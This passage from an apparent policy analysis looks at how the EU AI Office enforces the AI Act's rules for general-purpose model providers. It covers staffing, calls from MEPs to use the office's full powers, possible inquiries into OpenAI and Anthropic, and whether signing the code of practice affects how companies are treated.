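Virkkunen answered that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's own cybersecurity unit also help. She added that from August providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Her answer explains the powers well but only partly addresses staffing, since someone still has to write the questions and check the replies. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel through which downstream providers can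 report problems. It can also hire outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, without a new call for applicants.

Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the November open letter on verifying providers' claims. According to Uuk, the letter also urges the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. The Commission answers such calls by saying that dialogue comes first. Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court, but with no public evaluation so far, the office has yet to show that it can carry one out.

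### Signatories, other providers and missing notifications

The only two companies known to face possible investigations, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed all three chapters of the code. The cases began with incidents, so they do not show that the AI Office is harder on signatories. Google, which signed the code, and Meta, which refused to, also had incidents, but no inquiry into either company is publicly known. The Commission may have questioned them privately, or their incidents may have been less serious.

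The first requests show no clear preference for signatories either. The copyright letters went mainly to companies that had published no training summary or had ignored informal questions, and signatories could also do either of these things. The developers that did not receive the security questions had been in close contact with the Commission. Signatories may find such contact easier, but other providers can have it too. It will be easier to judge whether signing brings the promised benefits once the AI Office has publicly assessed a non-signatory's own measures.

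No known case concerns a missing notification. The reported questions deal with copyright, security, outside evaluation, monitoring and incidents, though some of the letters may also have asked about compute. Providers may all have filed on time, the office may have found gaps and dealt with them privately, or it may not know that a notification is missing.
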